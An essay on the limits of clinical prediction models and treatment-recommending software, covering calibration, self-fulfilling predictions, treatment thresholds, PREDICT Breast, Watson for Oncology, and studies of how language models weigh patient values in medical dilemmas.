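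A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Halving all four estimates would leave the AUC at 0.75 but make the estimates far too low. In the knee example, an estimate of 80% for every surgery patient would be perfectly calibrated for the patients surgeons selected, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be badly wrong for frail patients. Calibration matters more when a patient will use the number itself, for example to decide whether a 15-point gain is worth an operation. Neither test shows whether the treatment effect is right, because both compare estimates only with the results of treatments that patients actually had.

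### Accurate predictions that lead to worse care

An accurate prediction can still mislead if clinicians use it to change the care it depends on. van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of deaths from pneumonia that was intended to identify low-risk patients who could safely be treated at home. It rated people with asthma as low risk because, in the past, they had often received intensive hospital care that kept their death rate low. Sending them home would have removed that care.

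A similar problem affects QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during the study, so some patients may appear to be at low risk because similar people in the study started taking the drug.

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit. The figures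 below are invented to fit this example.

| | Everyone has radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumors have it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's discrimination improves because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

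In this example, a calibration check would reveal a change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But poor calibration can also be a good sign. If a model correctly identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors prescribe statins, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients for whom the change made no difference.

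Their proof covers a simple situation, in which clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. Their practical advice, which applies more widely, is to randomly choose which clinicians have access to the model and then compare how the two groups' patients do.

The best evidence that such predictions could be a problem comes from cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and most who die do so after doctors and families decide to limit or withdraw life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients at one US center who had died after the withdrawal of life support, or of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving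 the hospital alive if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% every expert who reviewed the case did.

In 69% of cases, all the experts put this chance below 5%, and nobody can know who was right. But a model that counts all these deaths as proof of a hopeless condition will give similar patients in the future a poor prognosis, which may lead doctors to withdraw life support again.

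Leaving those patients out of the data creates a different error. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same research program. Only 1,068 of the 2,497 patients had an outcome that showed whether they could recover, and 68% of those did recover, so a model trained on them alone estimated much higher chances of recovery for the other patients than the experts had. Shen and colleagues then trained a second model to agree more closely with the experts. On patients with known outcomes, the two models had almost identical AUCs (0.882 and 0.884). But the Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.116 for the first model and 0.407 for the second, because the second model's estimates were far too low for patients who did recover. AUC gives almost no basis for choosing between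 these models, yet they could lead a family to opposite decisions.

Some possible remedies change the data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This requires records of which decisions the predictions affected and leaves the model with less to learn from.

A model may also depend on clinicians' habits in ways its developers did not intend. In *A global log for medical AI* (2025), monitoring of a deployed risk model showed that it partly used recent laboratory tests as a sign that clinicians were worried. Its scores could therefore fall because nobody had ordered a new test, and a clinician might mistake the drop for recovery.

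### The choices inside an estimate: PREDICT Breast

PREDICT Breast is a free online calculator for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer. It shows how chemotherapy, hormone therapy and other further treatments are likely to change their survival. For its third version, described in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024) estimated prognosis from the records of 35,474 women in eastern England, using factors such as age, tumor size and the number of affected lymph nodes. They took the effect of chemotherapy from randomized trials rather than from these records, because doctors had chosen which women in the records would get it. The trials found that chemotherapy lowers the rate of death from breast cancer by about 22%.

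This avoids the error in the knee example, but it assumes the relative effect is the same for every woman. The absolute benefit still varies with each woman's risk. The table applies the 22% reduction to two invented patients and ignores deaths from other causes.

| Ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer without chemotherapy | Risk with chemotherapy | Absolute benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
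| 30% | 24.3% | 5.7 points |

A doctor could correctly tell both women that chemotherapy cuts the death rate by about a fifth. The doctor could also tell the first woman that it would prevent about two deaths among 100 women like her over ten years, or that about 98 of them would have the same result either way. These statements describe the same benefit, but the first makes it sound much larger. Giving her the risks without and with chemotherapy, such as "from 10 in 100 to 8 in 100", is the most informative, because she can calculate the relative reduction from them but can't calculate them from the relative reduction alone.

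Hospitals can also turn the estimate into something close to a recommendation. At the Cambridge Breast Unit, doctors usually advise against chemotherapy if the predicted ten-year benefit is below 3 points and in favor of it above 5. They would therefore usually advise the first woman against it and recommend it to the second. Between 3 and 5 points, the advice depends more on other factors, including what the patient prefers. A patient who would accept months of treatment for a 2-point gain has good reason to ask for the estimate as well as the advice.

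The developers also had to decide which outcomes to count. PREDICT Breast estimates survival but not the chance of recurrence, because the registry did not record it, and Grootes and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may matter to some patients. The third version includes deaths from other causes that chemotherapy and radiotherapy can bring about, but not non-fatal side effects. The tool's website, Predict, tells users to consider side effects too and refers them to cancer charities. A woman therefore has to weigh a survival figure against harms for which the calculator gives no number.

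The time period affects how large a treatment's benefit looks. PREDICT Breast gives results for 5, 10 and 15 years, and a treatment that prevents deaths year after year will usually show a smaller benefit at 5 years than at 15.

The comparison group also affects the estimate. The calculator's previous version relied on data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since. Grootes and colleagues applied both versions to the same women in the English West Midlands. The old version put 10,053 of them at medium or high risk, which would have made them candidates for chemotherapy. The new version, which compares women with more recent patients, moved 3,821 of these (38%) to low risk.

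### How well PREDICT Breast matches what happened

*External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test of this version, covering 221,636 Dutch and 84,928 Swedish women. The AUC was 0.75 in both countries. Calibration was nearly perfect in Sweden, but the calculator slightly underestimated deaths in the Netherlands. It overestimated deaths among women aged 40 or under, mainly those at high risk.

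A calculator can be accurate overall but make large errors for smaller groups. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, compared predicted with actual survival for 101,282 Dutch women. Overall, the calculator predicted that 78.7% would be alive after ten years, and 76.8% were. But among women over 75 with one common type of stage II tumor, it predicted 46.0% survival, and 33.8% survived. Among women under 50 with a rarer type at stage III, it predicted 48.5%, and 69.0% survived. The Dutch records did not show who smoked, so the researchers entered everyone as a non-smoker, which probably made some predictions too optimistic.

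The errors may also differ between countries. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool*, a test on 5,424 women in China, found that version 3.0 underestimated five-year survival for those over 75 by 9 percentage points, whereas in the Netherlands version 3.1 mostly overestimated ten-year survival at that age.

Version 3.1 overestimated survival by 6.7 points for Dutch women who had no drug treatment or radiotherapy after surgery. This group matters most for the decision because the calculator works out the benefit of treatment from a woman's risk without it. If the gap arose because the calculator predicted too few deaths from breast cancer, it also understates the benefit of chemotherapy. But the Dutch data did not include causes of death, and doctors may have spared some women further treatment because they were already ill with something else. Selection by doctors, like the surgeons'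 selection in the knee example, would then have biased the test of the calculator rather than the calculator itself.

These studies check predictions only for the treatment each woman received, so confidence in the predicted benefit still depends on the trials. The calculator shows no range of uncertainty for its estimates. An 80-year-old woman's survival estimate looks as exact as anyone else's, although it was 12 percentage points too high for many Dutch women of about that age.

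## Weighing the trade-offs, and whose values decide

Even perfect outcome estimates do not settle a choice between treatments, because someone still has to decide how much each outcome matters. For the arthritis patients in the previous section, a single value weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose that one operation in 20 causes a serious complication, such as a deep infection of the new joint (this 5% is invented, like the other knee figures). Surgery is then the better choice if

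chance of improvement with surgery − (chance of a serious complication × w) > chance of improvement without surgery

The weight w measures how bad a serious complication is compared with a missed improvement. For a patient with a w of 5, one serious complication is as bad as five missed improvements.

| Estimates | Calculation | Surgery is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 90% − 5% × w > 50% | w is below 8 |
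| Frail patients | 40% − 5% × w > 25% | w is below 3 |
| Raw records, fit and frail together | 80% − 5% × w > 30% | w is below 10 |

A fit patient with a w of 5 should choose surgery, because 90 − 25 is 65, which is more than 50. A fit patient with a w of 10 should not, because 90 − 50 is 40. Both choices are right, even though the two patients have the same knees and the same chances.

A frail patient with a w of 5 should decline surgery, because 40 − 25 leaves 15, against 25 without the operation. Software that relied on the raw records would have the patient's values right but the estimates wrong, so it would calculate 55 against 30 and recommend surgery. Getting the values wrong is just as harmful. Software with perfect estimates that assumed a w of 5 for everyone would wrongly recommend surgery to the fit patient whose w is 10.

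The exact value of w matters only for patients near the cut-off. Among 100 fit patients, 40 more improve with surgery and 5 have a serious complication, so the cut-off is 40/5, or 8. A clinician could ask a fit patient whether eight improvements for each serious complication looks like a good trade. If the patient clearly thinks so, their w is well below 8, and whether it is 2 or 6 doesn't change the choice.

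The formula ignores that frail patients probably have more complications than fit ones, that pain can improve a little or a great deal, and that every surgery patient goes through months of recovery. Each extra outcome needs its own weight. If a fit patient considers the recovery a tenth as bad as a missed improvement, surgery loses another 10 points and the cut-off for w drops from 8 to 6.

### The treatment threshold

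The same reasoning applies when the doubt is about the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a probability p of having a disease. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient has it and a net harm H if not. Treating is better than waiting if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced to medicine in the 1970s. If the benefit of treating a sick person is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, so a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of having the disease.

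Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a test, which has risks and errors of its own. This gives two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

Anyone who sets the cut-off for a model-based alert is also choosing B/H, the ratio of the benefit of acting on a real case to the harm of acting on a false alarm, whether or not they think of it that way. A cut-off of 10% estimated risk makes sense if the benefit is nine times the harm.

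Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, adapted the threshold to a common situation in which the diagnosis is already certain and the treatment is meant to prevent an event. They also added a term for the patient's values, which works like w in the knee formula. Treatment is worthwhile if

risk of the event without treatment > (w × risk of serious harm from treatment) ÷ relative reduction in the event

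Their example is people who have had a blood clot in a leg or lung. Nearly all of them should take a blood thinner for at least three months. After that, the risk of another clot falls, and deciding whether to stay on the drug means weighing new clots against bleeding. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes major bleeding in 2% of patients (invented figures). A patient who thinks a major bleed is as bad as a new clot should stay on the drug if their risk of another clot without it is above 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. For a patient who thinks a major bleed is four times as bad, the threshold is 10%. If both have a 5% risk, the first should stay on the drug and the second should stop.

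Many guidelines on clots classify patients by risk instead. They treat a five-year risk of recurrence above 30% as high, about 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that it is unclear how these cut-offs were calculated. The same question applies to the Cambridge Breast Unit's cut-offs for chemotherapy, which are gains of 3 and 5 percentage points in ten-year survival. They imply that the burdens of treatment become worth bearing at between three and five extra survivors per 100 women.

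### Dropping an option without a value judgment

Software can remove some options without knowing anything about the patient's values. The table gives invented estimates for a fit patient.

| Option | Much less pain after a year | Serious complication |
|---|---|---|
| Joint replacement | 90% | 5% |
| Joint replacement with an older implant | 85% | 6% |
| Partial joint replacement | 60% | 4% |
| Exercise program | 50% | 0% |
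| Injections | 45% | 0% |

The older implant relieves pain less often than the newer one and causes more complications, so no value of w could make it the better choice. Injections do worse than exercise on pain and no better on complications. Decision analysts call such options dominated because another option is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one.

This test is reliable only if the list of outcomes includes what matters to the patient. An exercise program takes hours every week, and a patient who looks after a disabled spouse may not have that time. With a column for effort, exercise no longer dominates injections. Choosing the columns is therefore a judgment about what matters. If survival were the only column, any chemotherapy that lengthened life on average would dominate no chemotherapy, however sick it made people. The estimates also have to be right for this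 patient. A gap of five points between exercise and injections might be chance, and someone whose last injection worked well has reason to doubt that the gap applies to them.

Partial replacement is harder to classify. Neither alternative dominates it, because it has fewer complications than full replacement and relieves pain more often than exercise. But by the formula it beats exercise only if w is below 2.5 and beats full replacement only if w is above 30, so no value of w makes it the best of the three. Software could therefore drop it without choosing a particular w, but that would assume that every patient trades pain against complications at a steady rate. A patient who refuses any operation with a risk above 4% does not trade this way, and partial replacement is that patient's best option.

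That leaves full replacement and exercise, and more data on outcomes cannot determine which to choose. Removing exercise from the list, putting surgery at the top and recommending surgery all require a value for w. Sorting the options by the chance of improvement sets w to zero, as if complications did not matter. Recommending surgery to every fit patient assumes that all of them have a w below 8.

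### Watson for Oncology

The best-known criticism of hidden weights concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. It took a patient's details from the medical record, searched hundreds of journals and textbooks, and sorted the treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ordered them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. Clinicians could also open the supporting literature and information on side effects.

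The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that systems like this threaten shared decision-making. The argument runs as follows.

1. The best treatment depends partly on what the patient values, so it can differ between two people with the same cancer.
2. Watson ranked treatments by one value, length of life, which was the same for everyone and which nothing on the screen presented as a choice.
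3. Patients' own values therefore came in only afterwards, as a reaction to a finished ranking.
4. Respect for autonomy requires patients' values to shape the ranking itself.

Few people would dispute the first premise for preference-sensitive decisions. A person with terminal cancer may prefer comfort to another round of chemotherapy, and McDougall argued that Watson could not take this into account. McDougall also feared that doctors and patients would think the computer had worked out the right answer, when it had only applied a particular priority.

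McDougall argues that going through the list with a doctor gives the patient a smaller role than shared decision-making does, even if the patient remains free to pick something lower down. The experiments on prediction sets lend this some support, since people nearly always picked an answer from the short list even when they could see every other answer. But those tasks had right answers, and a patient who knows they don't want chemotherapy may be less influenced by a list.

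McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the individual patient's values set the ranking. In the knee case, the patient would supply w. This goes further than designing software around a community's shared values, because patients with the same condition have different values. McDougall cites a precedent from city planning, a simulation that let people in a dispute state what mattered to them and then evaluated the alternatives by those values.

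Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. He argued that Watson supplied evidence quickly and cheaply, while the clinician and patient still made the choice. He added that the problem is not new, because doctors have always ranked and framed options for their patients. Di Nucci also thought such software could accommodate patients' varied values better than overworked oncologists can, which is closer to McDougall's remedy than to an objection. But he ends by warning against that remedy, because including patients' values in the calculation may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

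The distinction between advice and decisions works for evidence, such as the survival rate with each treatment. It works less well for a ranking, which already combines evidence with a view of what matters. The warning about opacity is a strong argument against a system that mixes values and evidence inside one model, since nobody could tell whether surgery came first because of the patient's chances or wishes. Software can avoid this by keeping them separate, as the knee formula does. A patient could see the 90%, 50% and 5%, change w, and see how the answer changes.

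*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) accepts McDougall's criticism and extends it to any system that ranks treatments, since ranking requires a measure such as length of life. It calls the result "machine paternalism". But it argues that value-flexible design is not necessary, because doctors can find out what a system aims for, tell the patient, and discuss whether the patient shares that aim.

This is cheaper than redesigning the software, and it would have been feasible with Watson, whose aim can be stated in one sentence. It depends on doctors having time for the conversation and on someone being able to look up the system's aim.

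Researchers can partly test whether such a system harms autonomy. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) proposes borrowing a measure from research on patient decision aids: value congruence, or how well patients' choices match what they say they care about. In the knee case, researchers could ask fit patients about complications and pain, then count how many of those with a w above 8 had surgery anyway. If that number rose after a hospital installed a ranking tool, the rise would be evidence for McDougall's worry.

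### Can anyone measure a patient's values?

Value-flexible software needs the patient's values as numbers, which are difficult to get. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main methods, which come from medical decision analysis. Each produces a utility, a number usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

- With a rating scale, patients simply score a state of health, for example from 1 to 10. This is easy, but it involves no risk or sacrifice, and treatment decisions involve both.
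- In the standard gamble, patients choose between living a number of years with a bad knee for certain and a gamble that gives them the same years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies p until they have no preference. If that happens at 90%, the utility of the bad knee is 0.9.
- In the time trade-off, patients say how many years with the bad knee they would exchange for fewer years in good health. Someone who thinks ten years with the knee are worth nine without it also gives it a utility of 0.9.

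The weight w follows from these numbers. Suppose a patient gives a utility of 0.90 to an improved knee and 0.80 to one that has not improved, and thinks a serious complication would take away 0.50. An improvement is then worth 0.10 and a complication is five times as bad, so w is 5. If the patient had given 0.85 to the unimproved knee, an improvement would be worth only 0.05 and w would be 10. That difference of 0.05 in one answer changes whether a fit patient should have surgery.

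Errors of that size are likely. According to Yu and colleagues, answers depend on the setting and on how the interviewer frames the question, are open to bias, and are hard to collect from many people. In the standard gamble, people who hate gambling with death will accept only a tiny risk, so they will seem not to mind the knee even if they do. People facing surgery for the first time may not have a settled view to report.

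Questionnaires that give a population's average utility avoid some of this, and health systems use them in deciding what to recommend to everyone. But an average can be wrong for any individual, and Yu and colleagues point out that applying it to individuals raises the question of autonomy again.

These problems count against precise rankings built on a patient's answers, but they don't justify a fixed weight, which is a guess made without asking the patient. A more cautious design would use a range. If a fit patient's answers put w between 2 and 6, the software can report that surgery suits them. If the range is 5 to 10, it should report that the choice depends on how they feel about complications. A longer conversation will then help more than another calculation.

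Doctors and guidelines also weigh trade-offs, as Di Nucci's reply suggests, and they seldom state the weights they use. Yu and colleagues find such weights even in a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for Black patients, which made the estimate more accurate by one measure. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay transplants, and a national task force recommended a new equation that balanced accuracy against fairness. A weight is therefore not worse simply because it is in software rather than in a doctor's head. The important questions are whether anyone can see the weight, whether the patient can change it, and how many patients it affects.

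### What language models weigh

Researchers have to infer a language model's trade-off weights from its choices, because no developer wrote them into the code. Similarly, one could infer that a fit patient who refuses surgery has a w above 8.

Blood sugar in type 1 diabetes makes a convenient test, because experts have written down their weights. High blood sugar does damage over years, while low blood sugar can cause confusion or a seizure within minutes. The Glycemia Risk Index is a score of how well a person's blood sugar is controlled, and a higher score is worse. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* explains how researchers derived it: 330 clinicians ranked the glucose records of 225 adults, and a statistical model reproduced their rankings. The weights therefore reflect clinicians' opinions, not patients' preferences or later illness.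 *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* gives the formula, in which each term is the percentage of time spent in that range:

index = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

Each percentage point of time with mildly low glucose adds 2.4 to the score, and each point with mildly high glucose adds 0.8, so the clinicians treated mild lows as three times as bad. Time in range, a simpler measure, counts both the same. The two measures can disagree about who is doing better, as with these invented patients.

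| | Mildly low | Mildly high | Time in range | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2% | 20% | 78% | 20.8 |
| Patient B | 8% | 8% | 84% | 25.6 |

Patient B does better on time in range and patient A does better on the index.

In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare pairs of made-up glucose profiles and turned the answers into a ranking. The newer models agreed more closely than the older ones with the index used for comparison. But when the researchers changed the profiles slightly, they found cases where models weighed mild lows against mild highs differently from the index, which the high average agreement had hidden. A person who lives alone and fears passing out at night would want to know whether a model gives lows more or less weight than the index does.

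A larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), examines dilemmas in which values conflict. It introduces a test called ValuePrism, revised in November 2026, with 50 cases that each offer two medically reasonable recommendations. Two physicians reviewed every case. Either recommendation serves some of four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) at the expense of others. In a case about a psychiatric hold, for example, doing good and avoiding harm favor one recommendation, while autonomy and justice favor the other.

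The researchers presented the cases to 12 models and a panel of US physicians. They then estimated the relative weight each model or physician gave to each principle, based on their choices.

Models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a case, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. Most models' weights fell within the physicians' range, and those of Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closest to the physicians' combined profile. The four outliers, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

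The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians is more reliable than the exact percentages. When other physicians relabeled which principles each option served, that ranking stayed much the same, but the top principle changed for six of the 12 models. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centers, and the comparison did not include patients. A physician panel that gives autonomy 43.7% of the weight may be closer to what patients want than a model that gives it 10%, but the study cannot establish that.

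The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake in a case, counting both sides equally, before favoring one side. A patient who saw their independence discussed in such an answer might reasonably assume that it had influenced the choice.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested that assumption more directly. It gave four models two cases drawn from the records of US patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length. The models made a recommendation and scored how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

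| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift after a preference | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the scores shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, and not always in the right direction. Basu's text gives this shift as 3 to 7% of the maximum, but the scores work out at 13 to 27%. A model's assumptions before the patient expressed any preference made a larger difference than most preferences did, since the gap between GPT-5.2 and the two most conservative models was 1.5 points.

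Basu then used one of the cases to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more notice of the patient's values. Asking it to score each treatment against those values, or to state its own default leaning first, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. Requiring it to list the values before reasoning did not help. None of the gains was statistically significant.

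This is a pilot with two cases, each run once per condition, and the models graded their own aggressiveness. A small shift is also not always a fault. A fit patient whose w goes from 2 to 6 should get the same recommendation both times, and one of Basu's patients had chest discomfort, which calls for some investigation whatever the person's outlook. A better test would use cases near the threshold, where a change in values ought to change the answer. ValuePrism's cases come closer to this. When its researchers reversed the value-laden sentences, the models they tested changed their choice 23% of the time, compared with 3% when asked the same question again. So the models do respond to values, though their choice usually stayed the same.

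### One set of weights for every patient

The models in ValuePrism differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but that variety does not help a patient whose hospital has installed only one of them. Chandak and colleagues warn of a "deployment monoculture," in which a highly consistent model becomes the usual source of advice and applies the same priorities to everyone, including people who do not share them.

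A model with a fixed w gives some patients the wrong advice, but surgeons who judge by their own weights can give wrong advice to more. Suppose that of 100 fit patients with bad knees, 70 have a w below 8 and should have surgery, and 30 have a w above 8 and should not. A model with a fixed w of 4 recommends surgery to all 100, so it is wrong for 30. Suppose instead that each patient sees one of ten surgeons at random, and that seven of the surgeons have a w below 8 and three have a w above 8. On average, the surgeons would advise 21 of the 70 against surgery and 21 of the 30 to have it, for a total of 42 wrong recommendations.

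Variety among doctors helps when a patient seeks a second opinion, though it does not in itself match patients with advice that suits them. Two of these surgeons will disagree nearly half the time, and the patient learns from the disagreement that the choice depends on something other than the state of the knee. If the patient asks the model again, it gives the same answer, which sounds like confirmation. The model's errors also all fall on the patients who mind complications most, at every hospital that uses it.

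One advantage of a fixed weight is that a hospital can find it and correct it once for everybody. Participants at a symposium on responsible AI in health care have proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels, to disclose a system's default leanings. Basu tried to supply the numbers for these labels, and the results suggest that one number per model would not be enough. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2 on both. The labels would also need updating with each new version of a model.

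Another option is to consult several models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues think this could show clinicians a wider range of views, but choosing the models and counting their votes would also be a value judgment. Reporting the models' disagreement might be more useful than a vote, because patients would hear different opinions, as they do when two surgeons disagree.

Steering one model to each patient's values would come closest to McDougall's remedy. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short but healthy 14-year-old whose family was considering growth hormone, and had it answer as the physician, the insurer and the boy's parents. Its assessment changed with the role. The model is therefore adaptable, but whoever writes the instructions controls how it adapts, and that could be an insurer as easily as a patient. Chandak and colleagues also cite evidence that models'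 default priorities are hard to override, which fits the small shifts in Basu's pilot.

In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from a wide range of people, both lay and professional, so that developers would have better evidence of what people want from such systems. This would improve on weights that come only from clinicians, as those in the blood-sugar index do. But people's weights would still vary, and a model set to the average would give the wrong advice to a fit patient with a w of 10 if the average were 5.

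## What is left to the patient

Patients weigh the same outcomes differently, which is an argument for software that shows options and likely outcomes instead of naming one treatment.

1. A choice that turns on a patient's values belongs to the patient.
2. A bare recommendation applies someone else's weights.
3. Seeing the options and their likely outcomes lets patients apply their own weights.

If all three are true, richer support respects patients better than a recommendation does. Each holds in many cases but has exceptions.

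### Whose choice it is, and whether patients can hand it over

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that the choice belongs to the patient partly because what is good for the patient depends on what the patient values. In their example, two people have the same cancer, and chemotherapy would give each of them six more months of life with a great deal of suffering. The treatment is worth having only for the one whose daughter will give birth in that time.

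The other reason is patients' authority over their own bodies. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a physician who recommends a treatment without discussing it and says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years". The physician is right about what suits the patient, and the patient has good reason to believe it. Muralidharan and colleagues still find this authoritarian, because the physician has taken over a decision that was the patient's to make.

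The patient in that example never asked the physician to decide, so it does not show that patients must always choose for themselves. Suppose a knee patient has heard what surgery and exercise involve, knows that both are reasonable, and asks the surgeon to pick. The surgeon may give the same advice as the thirty-year physician, but this patient granted the authority and can take it back. Some patients hand over the choice because they are exhausted, and others because they would blame themselves for a bad result if they had chosen. A clinician who insists that such a patient study the probabilities and decide alone also overrides what the patient wants.

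Delegation is autonomous only if patients know they have a choice to hand over. It also works badly if doctors don't know their patients' values and weigh the trade-offs by their own, as the surgeons in the earlier knee example did. Patients could delegate to software in the same way, but only if it first asked them what they care about.

A patient who delegates a decision can look like one who never knew there was a choice. Some patients told an expert interviewed by Desai and colleagues that their goal was whatever their provider said, and they may have been either. A clinician can usually find out by asking patients how much of the decision they want to make.

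### A right answer and a reason for it

A recommendation can reflect the patient's own values. Software could ask a fit knee patient how much complications matter and recommend a single treatment based on the answer. The second premise, that recommendations apply someone else's weights, is therefore true of Watson for Oncology, which ranked everyone's treatments by the same measure, but not of every recommendation.

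Muralidharan and colleagues argue that even a recommendation that fits is not enough, because patients are owed a justification as well as a correct answer. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and a few months to live, and wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would be better for her, but his software recommends palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to shrink the cancer. Developers trained the software to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply time alive by a score for quality of life. Bob can't explain the recommendation, but he follows it because studies have found that the software's advice leads to better results on average than physicians' own judgment.

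Invented figures show how the software could be right by its own measure and wrong for Alice.

| | Palliative care | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time alive | 4 months | 7 months |
| Quality of life (0 to 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Quality-adjusted months | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Likely to be alive for the birth | No | Yes |

But Alice and Bob do not have these figures, and others are possible. The software may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months either, in which case palliative care would suit her too. They cannot tell which is the case just from knowing what the software maximizes, so Bob would be guessing if he followed or ignored the recommendation on that basis alone.

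Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a treatment must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to see why it does. They doubt that McDougall's value-flexible software, which ranks treatments by each patient's stated values, can meet either condition. A short questionnaire would miss something like a granddaughter's birth, and one long enough to capture it would be impractical. A patient's values also change, for example when a dying patient learns that a daughter is pregnant.

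They argue that explaining how the software works would not solve this, because Alice needs to know whether there is a good reason for palliative care, given what she cares about, rather than how the software weighed its inputs. They sketch a hypothetical system, Justifiable AI, in which a second model writes possible justifications for the first model's recommendation. In Alice's case, it might write that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and would moderately reduce her quality of life. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice replies that six months is all she wants, and she and Bob choose chemotherapy.

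The main weakness of this design is that the justification need not match the first model's grounds for its recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues accept this deliberately, since a sound reason is useful whatever its source. But suppose the first model recommended palliative care because it predicted that Alice would die within three months even with chemotherapy, and the second model's justification mentioned only quality of life. Alice would reject the recommendation for a reason unrelated to it, and would go through chemotherapy without living to see the birth.

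Showing Alice her chance of surviving six months with each treatment would avoid the problem. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that software already makes recommendations based on value judgments and will probably continue to, and that factual estimates may need justifying too. Both points are fair, but justifying an estimate means showing that it is accurate. Bob is better placed than Alice to judge accuracy, while only Alice can judge how much the six months matter to her.

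### Steering patients who do see options

The third premise holds only if a display of options and outcomes gives patients what they need. A display can also steer them without recommending anything, for example by leaving out a treatment or reporting a 2-percentage-point benefit as a 22% reduction in risk.

Joint Insights, the decision aid for knee arthritis, shows how this can happen in a careful design. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: an education module on surgical and non-surgical treatment; three questions about pain relief, recovery time and surgical risk; and a prediction module that estimates the patient's chances of a meaningful improvement and of a complication after knee replacement.

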